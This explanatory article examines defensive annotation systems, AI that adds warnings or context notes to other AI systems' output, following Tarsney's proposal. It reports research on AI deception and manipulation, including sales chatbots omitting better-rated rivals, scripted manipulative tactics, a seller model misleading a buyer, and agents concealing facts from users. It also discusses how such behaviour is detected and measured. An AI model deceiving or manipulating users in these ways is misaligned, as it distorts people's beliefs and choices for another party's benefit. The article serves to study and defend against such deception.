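# Defensive AI systems that add context to AI-generated statements: design, feasibility and failure modes

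## What a defensive annotation system is and who proposed it

A defensive annotation system is an AI system that reads what other AI systems write and attaches warnings or short explanatory notes for the human reader, without blocking or rewriting anything. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed such systems in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) as one protection against AI models that mislead people, whether on someone's orders or, in future, for their own ends. They belong to a wider class of AI systems that Tarsney calls *defensive systems*, which detect or counteract misleading statements by other AI systems. The part that attaches the warnings and notes is the *annotator*.

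In Tarsney's sense, a statement is misleading if it tends to move people away from the beliefs or choices they would endorse after seeing the relevant information and having time to think. Even a true statement can do this. Suppose a buyer asks a dealer's sales chatbot whether a certain car is safe, and the chatbot truthfully replies that the car won a safety award this year but leaves out that a rival car won one from a more credible organisation. In Tarsney's original example, a car manufacturer does this in its advertising. Tarsney counts it among the mild deceptions that people can live with, because they expect it from advertisers and adjust. AI can do this on a larger scale, because one system can tailor the same half-truth to millions of buyers.

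An annotator could respond in several ways. A *flag* is a bare warning, such as "This statement may mislead." It takes a second to read but doesn't help the buyer choose a car. A *note* supplies the missing information, usually with sources: "The award is real, but it comes from a motoring magazine. A rival model won this year's award from an independent crash-test body." (The magazine and the crash-test body are invented.) A correct note helps the buyer choose. A *track-record warning* describes the speaker's past behavior: "This dealer's chatbot often leaves out better-rated rivals." It is most useful for the chatbot's next claim, which nobody has checked yet.

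### Single statements and patterns

Tarsney gives defensive systems two roles. They can assess whether particular statements are misleading and supply context. They can also assess whole AI models, and the companies or political campaigns that use them, for patterns of misleading behaviour. The car example shows why both matter. If the chatbot omits the better-rated rival once, it could be an accident. If it does so in nine conversations out of ten, the omission is probably deliberate, but an annotator that sees one conversation at a time can't detect the pattern.

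In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, a chat interface that combines the two roles on a small scale. A small tag appears beneath any reply in which the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, and names the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlights the phrase, names the tactic, and shows the hidden incentive it may serve. A separate summary, styled like a nutrition label, gives the share of replies so far that used such a tactic. But DISARM's memory covers only one conversation with one user, which is far too little to judge a company by.

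*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the larger version as a browser widget. It would collect a public actor's past statements, sample specific claims, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, score each kind, and attach a "health warning" to actors with bad records. The widget would test factual claims against primary sources, but the award claim agrees with those sources perfectly, so a dealer could mislead every customer this way and keep a spotless rating. To catch the dealer, a track-record warning would have to count omissions, which are much harder to score.

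### From a sentence to a note

The annotator must first determine whether a machine wrote the text. This is trivial in the dealer's chat window, but not in a product review or a campaign text message.

Next, the system picks out the claims worth checking. The reply about the car might also contain a greeting, a price and a compliment on the buyer's taste, and not all of these need a check. The buyer infers the harmful claim, that this car is safer than the alternatives, from a reply that never states it. Automated fact-checkers often split a text into small claims and check each one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that such a split may preserve truth and still lose what the original implied.

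The system then judges whether the claim needs context, and the design depends on this judgement. Ordinary fact-checking applies a narrower test. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true. Adding the rival's award would not change the verdict. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how people ask for claims to be verified, similarly instructed an AI checker not to count missing context against a post as long as its central claim holds. The checker could mark an accurate post as materially misleading only in a secondary field, though this is the main judgement an annotator has to make.

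Manipulative tactics are hard to detect automatically. Smith and colleagues tried to build an AI classifier that would spot them from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. DISARM therefore takes its tags from the manipulative chatbot's own plan for each reply. The researchers could read these plans because they had built the chatbot, but no dealer will share its chatbot's plans.

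Narrower and more overt categories seem easier to label consistently, at least for people. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) scripted a chatbot to use five kinds of manipulation, including hollow flattery and favouritism towards a brand. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.78 when judging whether a given turn contained any of the five.

Automated fact-checking usually retrieves evidence late. *ContextClaim* (2026) gives the standard order: detect claims, match them against claims that have already been checked, retrieve evidence, and verify. This order doesn't work for the car example, because nothing in the sentence about the award indicates that a better award exists, so the annotator can't tell that context is missing until it searches. *ContextClaim* retrieves evidence earlier, to help decide which claims can be checked, and an annotator probably has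 to do something similar. Matching is still useful, because a system that has researched the award for one buyer can reuse the note for later buyers.

The last step is to write the note and display it. In AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog beside the chat window barks when a separate model classifies a reply as manipulative. The alert names the suspected category and includes a question for the user to think about, but the chatbot's reply is left unchanged. One of the test conversations is very similar to the car example. The chatbot describes Hotel A warmly in two or three sentences and Hotel B in one flat sentence, although Hotel A costs more and has lower Google ratings. The alert is still closer to a flag than to a note, because the user has to look up the ratings.

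### Neighbours and ancestors

An *output filter* also sits between a model and its reader, but it removes or alters text. In the car case, it could only forbid the dealer to mention a real award. Tarsney avoids bans of that kind and appeals to the older ideal that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech. *Human fact-checkers* add speech, but they would never see a private sales chat, and they could not keep up if they did. Tarsney estimates that it would take thousands of hours of human work to directly measure the misleading tendencies of even one model, by comparing people's beliefs before and after exposure with their considered views.

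The earliest related idea in AI safety research is *debate*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. They then add the sort of context that an annotator would add. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

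Tarsney lists the differences between debate and annotation. Debaters argue back and forth over a question fixed in advance, and they are usually copies of the same model or close to it. An annotator has to respond to whatever turns up, from any model, and may post a single reply. Because the speaker never sees that reply, a bad note goes uncorrected, whereas a debater can correct an opponent's bad objection, as with the passport. Good results for debate, such as the finding in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), therefore carry over to annotation only in part.

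In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) focused instead on the AI that makes the statements. They proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The award claim meets this standard because it is true. For misleading truths, they suggested asking the chatbot to check itself. The buyer could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind about the car. A chatbot that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to admit that it might, and a refusal to answer would look suspicious.

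Tarsney calls this useful but insufficient. People who read an advertisement cannot question it, unwary users won't think to ask, and a capable system might discourage the right questions or answer them with more misleading truths. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that a separate monitor need not serve the interests of whoever runs the chatbot, which is perhaps the stronger point in the case of the car.

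Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, came closer to annotation by proposing disclaimers on manipulative systems and AI filters for what people read. An early objection appears in the essay's pessimistic scenario, where technology companies deploy AI that replies to posts with "context" and optimise the replies for success against disinformation. This ends up very close to optimising for persuasion, with experts and authorities choosing the target beliefs. Tarsney's later proposal partly addresses this objection, since it would train the annotator towards the conclusions people reach after sustained inquiry of their own.

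The first experimental support came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues. William Saunders was also an author of *Truthful AI*. They had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then asked other people to find it. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when shown eight critiques from an AI model. Most of the critiques concerned things the summary had left out, which is encouraging for the car example, where the flaw is also an omission. But the model had the full source text to compare with the summary, whereas an annotator has to find the rival's award on the internet without knowing it exists.

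Tarsney, whose paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, cites this experiment as evidence that language models are already reasonably well equipped for the task. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), published in the same month as the 2024 version of Tarsney's paper, listed AI that flags dishonest conversation tactics and AI that constantly fact-checks what a person reads.

By December 2025, *Design Sketches* had turned such ideas into product outlines. One extends Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that shows a reader-written note beneath a post if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. In Forethought's version, AI would write the notes, and they would appear on any web page. Another outline, "rhetoric highlighting", would underline loaded language, selective quotation and misused citations as a person reads. Unlike Tarsney's narrower proposal,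 neither needs to determine who wrote the text, because both would cover human as well as machine writing.

### Counting mistakes

Four numbers describe how often an annotator gets it right. The *true positive rate* is the share of cases it should flag that it does flag. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases it should leave alone that it flags anyway. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that it should flag. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and this is the one that readers experience. With $b$ for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

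$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1-b)}$$

In the AI Watchdog study, two human coders each read 150 chatbot turns, of which 51 were meant to be manipulative and 99 neutral. Each coder flagged 45 of the 51 and 2 of the 99. An annotator that performed like either coder would have a true positive rate of 88%, a false positive rate of 2% and, at this sample's base rate of 34%, a precision of 96% (45 of 47).

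That base rate came from the researchers' script. The same coder, equally careful, would do much worse on material where manipulation is rarer:

| Base rate | Right flags per 10,000 statements | Wrong flags per 10,000 statements | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3,000 | 133 | 96% |
| 10% | 882 | 182 | 83% |
| 1% | 88 | 200 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 202 | 4% |

These figures are rough, because the false positive rate is estimated from only two wrong flags and the chatbot may sometimes have failed to follow its script, in which case the coder was right to disagree with the script. But the pattern doesn't depend on these details. If one statement in a hundred misleads, catching every one would raise the annotator's precision only from 31% to 33%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 47%.

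## "Misleading": the standard the system applies

An annotator needs a rule for deciding which statements to annotate. Tarsney proposes annotating misleading statements, meaning those that are either deceptive or manipulative. A statement is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

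A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* when she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. The car buyer would meet these conditions after reading the criteria for both awards, the crash-test results and the owners' reports, and taking a few days to decide. The conditions are only "semi"-ideal because Tarsney requires less than philosophers usually do. The buyer sees no private information, such as the manufacturer's internal tests, her time is limited, and she may misunderstand some of what she reads or reason poorly about it. Tarsney requires less so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude.

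Tarsney's definition also depends on what a fully informed person would "endorse". If a chatbot recommends that a car buyer look up crash tests, a fully informed version of her wouldn't need to, because she has already read them. She would still advise her uninformed self to look them up, so the chatbot isn't manipulating her. Tarsney dropped an earlier version of the definition, which relied on what the informed person would do herself, because of cases like this.

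Tarsney wanted the definition to meet three requirements. First, it had to cover more than falsehoods, since people can also mislead with biased selections of facts, false hints and riddles. For example, the Delphic oracle told Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, but didn't tell him that the empire would be his own. Second, the definition could not depend on any claim about what an AI believes or intends. Philosophers dispute whether current systems have beliefs at all, and a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it has them. Third, it had to judge a statement by the addressee's own reflective view rather than by what someone else thinks she ought to believe.

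This last requirement is unusual. Suppose a person would overreact to evidence about vaccine side effects. An AI that hid the evidence would leave her with a more accurate belief about vaccine safety, so a standard based on accuracy would permit hiding it and might even require it. Tarsney rejects this as paternalism. In practice, the AI's developers or regulators would have to decide which beliefs are justified and which choices are good.

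### Overshooting

Suppose the buyer is judging whether the car is safer than average for its class. She thinks this is 60% likely, and after thorough research she would think it 70% likely. The chatbot's praise raises her estimate to 95%. The praise moves her in the right direction, but it is still deceptive because she ends up 25 percentage points from 70%, when she started 10 points away.

Tarsney also suggests a standard measure from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which works for questions with more than two answers as well. For a yes-or-no question, with $q$ for the semi-ideal probability and $p$ for the actual one:

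$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For the buyer's first belief this gives $0.7\ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.4)$, or about 0.02 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). For her final belief it gives about 0.32. Other end points show where the two measures part ways:

| Buyer's belief | Distance from 0.7 | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (before the chat) | 0.10 | 0.022 |
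| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.324 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.778 |

If the praise had brought her confidence to 80%, it would count as harmless under simple distance but slightly deceptive under divergence. Divergence also penalises overconfidence much more heavily, growing without limit as she approaches certainty. Tarsney doesn't settle on one measure, so a few borderline verdicts depend on which one the designer picks.

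Notes can also overshoot. If an alarming note moves the buyer from 95% to 30%, she is 40 points from her semi-ideal belief instead of 25, so the note is itself deceptive.

Tarsney only ranks choices, because there is no obvious way to measure how far apart they are. Suppose the buyer would have bought the rival car, but the chatbot's reply makes her buy this one. The reply is manipulative if her informed self would regard this car as the worse choice for someone in her position. If she was going to buy this car anyway, the same reply isn't manipulative, though it may still be deceptive.

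### Rival standards

Other definitions rely on a third party's judgement of what is true, and several also depend on the AI's aims or beliefs. They lead to quite different conclusions about the dealer's chatbot and its award claim.

The award claim passes the negligent-falsehood standard of Evans and colleagues, which they deliberately kept narrow. They would also like AI systems to avoid misleading truths, but they consider that aim too vague to enforce. They think that tracing harm to a statement is expensive and misses victims who never notice the deception. Under their procedure, evaluators use only the statement and its context to estimate whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, then check whether an AI system could have known. In one of their examples, an AI selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent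 if almost all similar systems would have said something more accurate or admitted that they didn't know.

Even this procedure depends partly on how listeners interpret a statement. When a statement is ambiguous, Evans and colleagues would weight each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means highest but false if it means largest by volume, so its score depends on how likely listeners are to adopt each meaning.

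Ward and colleagues (2023) stay closer to the traditional account of human deception. They define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that they define belief by behaviour: a system believes something if it acts as though it were true and would act differently on observing that it was false. A tester could apply this to the dealer's chatbot by telling it that the rival has no award and checking whether its reply changes. But if it recites its own award whatever the rivals have won, the tester can't infer from its behaviour what it believes about them. A crude chatbot that always ignores competitors would therefore be harder to classify as deceptive than one that omits them selectively, though both could mislead buyers equally.

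*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The AI doesn't need to literally have beliefs or goals. It only has to produce false beliefs regularly, as a result of optimising for something other than truth, such as sales. The dealer's chatbot would qualify if it regularly left out better-rated rivals and buyers came away with a false belief, but a single omission wouldn't be enough.

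*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) adapts a definition from research on animal signals. A receiver registers a signal, or the absence of one, and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The response would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was true, but that thing is not true. This fits the car example well, because the silence about the rival counts as part of the signal. The sale benefits the dealer, but it is less clear what would benefit a chatbot. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at the objective the AI was trained on, or at objectives inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the first option too narrow and thinks the second brings back most of the trouble with attributing desires to machines.

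Tarsney's definition depends on what the buyer would end up believing once she had seen both awards, so nobody has to decide which award is more credible. If she would still prefer the magazine's award after reading how each body tests its cars, the omission may not have deceived her.

### Deception or honest error

Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to the signaller to distinguish deception from error. Tarsney's definition has no such condition, and critics have focused on its absence.

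Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress from 2026, gives two examples of statements that Tarsney's definition counts as deceptive. In the first, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so on a Monday she believes it is Tuesday, and she shows John the phone to convince him. Most people would say she made a mistake, but her statement is deceptive in Tarsney's sense because it moves John away from what he would believe with full information. The second example involves an AI model. Suppose that no seahorse emoji exists, but the model has learned from internet forums that one does. It tells a user so and links to one of the forums as proof. Thormann points out that the definition would also count hallucinations as deceptive whenever they convince people, and flattery that a model has picked up as a mere reflex.

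Thormann's alternative uses simplified versions of belief and desire, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. These are internal states that function together to guide behaviour, so that the system tends to bring about what it g-desires, given what it g-believes. Even a thermostat has them, in a very limited way, because it combines a measured temperature with a target. A system *strategically deceives* someone if it causes them to hold a false belief that it g-believes to be false, and does so because it g-desires that they hold this belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it. The emoji answer is not strategic deception under this definition, because the model itself represents the emoji as real.

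This objection has little force when the system annotates single statements. A user who has just been told about an emoji that doesn't exist needs a note, whatever happened inside the model. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not deception in general. The alternative would also be hard for an outside annotator to use, because it requires inspecting the internal states of someone else's model. Thormann reviews the research on such states and concludes that the evidence does not yet show whether language models have g-beliefs and g-desires that play the required role.

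The objection matters more when a defensive system rates whole models or companies. Thormann argues that a system capable of strategic deception can adapt to what each listener already knows and is disposed to believe, so it is more likely to succeed than one that merely makes errors. Tarsney partly grants this in a footnote, saying that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. A track-record warning that doesn't distinguish careless chatbots from strategically deceptive ones would be a poor guide to their future behaviour. Dung (2025) offers a finer description in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*. On this account, a system can deceive, at minimum, if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then profiles such systems along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination,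 explicitness and situational awareness.

Misleading behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model calculated to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the program selects the denial for its effect on anyone, even though the result looks like deceit. Shkolnikov accepts that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, but finds them too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. He proposes checking whether a model favours falsehood only when it brings a benefit. In his example, denying a real insider trade protects the gains, while confessing to one that never happened achieves nothing.

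His test uses the scores a model assigns to possible answers, but a rough version would work without access to those scores. If the dealer's chatbot omits rival awards when they are better and mentions them when they are worse, incompetence is a poor explanation for the pattern.

Records can also help to separate error from deceit. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, defines deception behaviourally, as a statement to the user that materially misleads about the task or the agent's actions or results. It uses the agent's log to exclude many honest errors. For example, an agent that trusted a corrupted tool result does not count as deceptive if it had no reason to notice the corruption. Leaving out a fact counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and the reply would leave the user with a false understanding. If a log showed that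 the dealer's chatbot had retrieved the rival's award before answering, the omission could meet all of these conditions, but outsiders will rarely have such a log.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) expresses doubt that strategic deception can be studied without talking about mental states, but acknowledges that it might be more fruitful to detect false statements regardless of what the model believes. An annotator mainly needs this simpler kind of tool, extended to cover misleading statements as well as false ones.

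### Hard cases

A true statement can mislead by implying something false. For example, a campaign's AI might text voters that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under its plan, when in fact everyone will. Tarsney makes this point with the same sentence, spoken by a politician. Many readers will infer that other people's taxes will rise and theirs won't. An economist who has studied the plan won't infer this, so the text deceives some readers but not others. An annotator therefore needs to consider the likely audience as well as the facts.

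To encourage a user to exercise, a fitness app tells her that a week of jogging will transform her health. This is deceptive because it exaggerates what one week can do. It is also manipulative if she would choose not to jog when accurately informed. If she would still choose to jog, the exaggeration moved her towards a choice she endorses, so it isn't manipulative. A note about what a week of jogging does would be right in both cases, but in the second, only the deception part of the definition justifies it.

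Suppose a gambler reasons badly. After a run of reds at roulette, he believes that black has a 60% chance on the next spin, and he still believes it after reading about probability for several days. A chatbot then tells him that earlier spins don't affect the next one and that the chance is just under half, and he accepts this. The chatbot has moved him away from his semi-ideal belief, so by this standard its correct statement is deceptive.

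This awkward result follows directly from the decision to judge statements by the person's own reflective view. It may be rarer than it first seems, because the gambler's reading included the same explanation. If the explanation convinces him only when the chatbot gives it, he is probably deferring to the chatbot and not following the argument. Tarsney could reply that he wants to discourage such deference. Still, no sensible designer would want an annotator to warn people about a correct answer. The definitions of Ward, Park and Kenton and their colleagues avoid the problem because they all require a falsehood somewhere, but then somebody has to decide what is false, which seems a minor drawback for matters as settled as roulette.

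Whether an article misleads can depend on who reads it, because informed people disagree. Suppose two readers each think it 50% likely that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. After long study, one would say 80% and the other 20%. An AI-written article that moves both to 60% brings the first reader closer to her considered view and takes the second further from his. An annotator could tailor its notes to each reader, but it would have to predict what each would conclude after long study, and those predictions could easily become stereotypes. A practical substitute is the agreement across political camps that Community Notes requires, known as *bridging*.

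Evans and colleagues would judge statements on contested questions by how confidently they are made. They would penalise a flat assertion that minimum wages don't reduce employment, but allow a hedged version that mentions the disagreement. An AI could also report what surveys of economists have found. This approach would suit an annotator, which can note that a claim is contested without taking a side.

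The definition starts to fail for philosophical questions, such as those about free will or the foundations of morality. "Enough time, given how hard the question is" has no clear meaning when people who have studied a question for their whole careers still disagree. A reader's final view might also depend on which book she read first. If so, she has no single set of semi-ideal beliefs, and there is no fact about whether a statement moved her away from them. An annotator can still check related questions that do have answers, such as whether a chatbot described an argument correctly or left out a well-known objection to it.

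A more general difficulty is deciding which question to judge a statement against. A chemistry tutor that describes electrons as tiny planets circling a nucleus misleads the pupil about electrons but may help her understand chemical bonds. Almost any fairly long statement will move somebody away from their considered view about something. Tarsney's definition is always relative to a question, which keeps it from classing every statement as misleading, but the annotator can't use it to determine which questions matter to the reader.

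### Measuring it directly

In principle, researchers could measure how misleading an AI system is without settling any of these disputes. They would record what people believe or choose before and after exposure to the system's output, and what they endorse after long inquiry under conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. They would repeat this for many people and many questions, including cases where someone has instructed the system to persuade. Evaluators could then publish trust scores, developers could train on the results, and regulators could ban the worst models.

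Tarsney considers this "not remotely realistic" at scale and estimates that it would take thousands of hours per model. A hundred questions, with thirty people researching each one for an hour, would take 3,000 hours, and a hard question could need more than an hour. The results would also apply only to the model tested. Companies and campaigns can cheaply retrain a base model for their own purposes, and a version retrained to mislead would be credited with the base model's good score. The test is also hard to design, because reading the chatbot's reply may influence a person's later research, and someone who has done the research first can't unlearn it before reading the reply. The test would probably need separate groups, so it would measure average effects rather than the effect on any one person.

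His solution is to collect such data only once per generation of AI systems and use it to reward the annotator in training. He points to a 2018 project by Owain Evans and colleagues that tried to predict the results of careful deliberation from a few slow judgements and many quick ones, including some in political fact-checking. A cheaper option is to have people investigate a statement themselves and then rate how helpful the annotator's reply was.

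The closest experiment replaces the long inquiry with an answer key. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models play both sides of a conversation. In one of four scenarios, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and view a house. The researchers specified the house's true features, and a model playing the buyer reported its beliefs about them. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is the growth in the buyer's error per message:

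$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the house's true features, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ messages. The double bars mean the sum of the errors over all features. If the house has no garage, and four messages raise the buyer's belief that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9 while the buyer's other beliefs stay the same, the score is 0.4 divided by 4, or 0.1.

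Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of the false statements. This supports Tarsney's view that the effect on the listener matters more than literal falsehood, at least as a description of what people call deceptive. It is less clear that the truth of the resulting beliefs matters as much. A measure of how far the buyer's beliefs moved in either direction had a correlation of 0.74, and 60 conversations are too few to conclude much from the difference between 0.74 and 0.79.

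The answer key makes this an objective measure, which Tarsney wanted to avoid, though that hardly matters when the question is whether there is a garage. It would matter for minimum wages, where he and his critics would disagree and no one can write an answer key. The simulated buyer is also a weak substitute for a person, because the researchers made it naive and gave it no reason to suspect the seller.

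Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure to train the seller, rather than an annotator. The seller's misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned version of the model. Its task success score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, which may mean that some of the standard model's success came from misleading the buyer.

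## "Machine-written": how the system knows what to annotate

Tarsney's annotator covers only AI-generated statements, which can be hard to identify on a public review site. A customer may have written every word of a glowing review, had a chatbot fix the spelling, or typed "write me a five-star review" and pasted in the result.

### Mixed authorship

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text's *ideas*, what its author decided to say, from its *prose*, the words that express them. Either can come from a person or a model. A car owner who writes a complaint about the car in Polish and has a chatbot translate it into English supplies only the ideas. A marketer who asks a chatbot for the most persuasive selling points and rewords them by hand supplies only the prose. Most people would more readily call the translated complaint machine-written,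 even though a machine chose what the marketer's text tells buyers and what it leaves out.

In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) set out seven definitions of AI-generated text, five of them already in use. A common one calls a whole document AI-generated if the share of AI-written tokens (words or parts of words) reaches some threshold. If a chatbot wrote 120 words of a 400-word review, the share is about 0.3, so the review counts as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.25 but as human-written at 0.5. Researchers often don't state which threshold they use.

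Under other definitions, the system labels each sentence separately or looks for the points where the writer changes. An *intent-based* definition depends on the prompt, so "fix my grammar" might be acceptable where "invent a fault in the rival car" would not be. A *content-based* definition depends on what the AI-written sentence claims. The remaining two are based on whether the words resemble human writing in general or the supposed author's earlier writing, regardless of who produced them.

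The content-based definition of "machine-written" comes closest to what an annotator needs, but a detector that works under one definition may fail under another. Dycke and colleagues collected more than 350 texts from 99 people, who wrote in an editor that logged every edit, prompt and AI suggestion. The detectors they tested on these texts often did well only under particular definitions.

### Whether the system needs to know

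Forethought's plan to annotate both human and machine writing is appealing because an advertisement that omits the rival's award misleads buyers just as much when a human wrote it.

Tarsney has a reason for singling out AI. Attaching counter-speech to what someone says limits speakers' usual freedom to decide what to leave out and listeners' usual freedom to decide which arguments to hear. He thinks the speed of AI progress may justify these limits, because machine-made persuasion could do a lot of harm before people learn to be sceptical. That argument doesn't extend to what people say themselves, such as a neighbour's opinion of a car.

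He also worries about governments or technology companies attaching critical notes only to content they dislike. He objects much less if all content carries notes, or if all AI-generated content does. But the second policy is only as even-handed as the system's detection of AI-generated content. If the system recognises half of the AI-written texts, only that half gets notes, and authors who hide their use of AI avoid them.

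How much the system needs to know about a text's authorship depends on what it attaches. A factual note, such as the one about the rival's award, is just as accurate under a human-written review, so mistaking a person for a machine does little harm. With an "AI wrote this" flag, the same mistake can be a false accusation. A track-record warning needs the most information, because the system has to connect the text to a particular model or company. A sensible design would probably annotate as much text as it has the resources to check, and use signs of machine authorship mainly to decide what to check first.

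### Disclosure

The simplest way to find out how someone produced a text is for the publisher to disclose it. Tarsney starts from "bot or not" laws, which require a label on AI-generated content, and would strengthen them with further rules. A *which bot* rule would require the label to identify the exact version of the model, so that defensive systems could learn which versions tend to mislead. A *what prompt* rule would attach the prompt. If the dealer had told its chatbot never to mention rival awards, the annotator could read that instruction. An *original output* rule would attach the model's full, unedited reply, to protect against campaigns that quote a trustworthy model selectively. Tarsney imagines a mark with a QR code that links to all this information.

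These rules have some gaps. Developers may replace a model before anyone has collected enough of its output to judge it, so Tarsney suggests testing models before release, much as regulators crash-test cars. The dealer could also train the omission into the model, leaving nothing suspicious in the prompt. Users may also have good reasons not to publish their prompts, which often contain private or commercially sensitive information.

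An honest disclosure can still be too vague to use. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) objects that "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" is often true but weak, since it could refer to a spelling check or a whole argument. He proposes describing each section or paragraph separately, including how the AI contributed and how somebody reviewed the result. This would let an annotator distinguish the Polish owner from the marketer, provided the marketer is honest.

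### What the law requires

The law requires much less than Tarsney calls for. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the marking duty for new generative models.

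A code of practice offers what the European Commission describes as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. The code's methods include digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, according to the law firm PLMJ. About 190 organisations have signed it. The magazine Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that agreed to the rules, and reports an exception for very short text. That exception could matter a good deal to an annotator, because campaign messages and product comments are often very short.

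Ordinary readers can't see a machine-readable mark, and the duty to tell them directly is narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, that duty generally covers only AI-generated text published to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody holds legal responsibility for publishing it. An advocacy group could therefore have a model draft an article about taxes, have an editor review it, and publish it without a label.

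California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time, but its marking duties cover images, video and audio, not text. An older state law, SB 1001, is closer to the car example. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about the fact that it is a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The dealer could comply by having the chatbot disclose that it is a chatbot, and still leave out the rival's award.

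China's rules go further on text. Since September 2025, they have required visible labels on much AI-generated text and hidden labels in file metadata, which platforms must check. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds only other traces. An annotator could copy this grading, because it gives readers some idea of how strong the evidence is.

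### Developers' records

A developer can keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare suspect texts with the copies. In 2024, Tarsney thought this more promising than watermarks. Watermarking even a 1,000-word essay was proving difficult, and a few sentences might never be long enough to encode a full prompt and output. Developers could also use their records to catch customers who break transparency rules and end their access.

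The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* outlines an optional public version. Search engines would index the replies of free chatbots, and a reader who highlighted a sentence would see any exact matches. If a claim about carrots and cancer appeared in a chatbot's records but in no reliable source, the reader would have a reason to doubt it. The same search would also show matches on ordinary websites, which might include fact-checking pages about a claim that ginger works far better than chemotherapy. Those pages would be useful whether a person or a chatbot wrote the claim.

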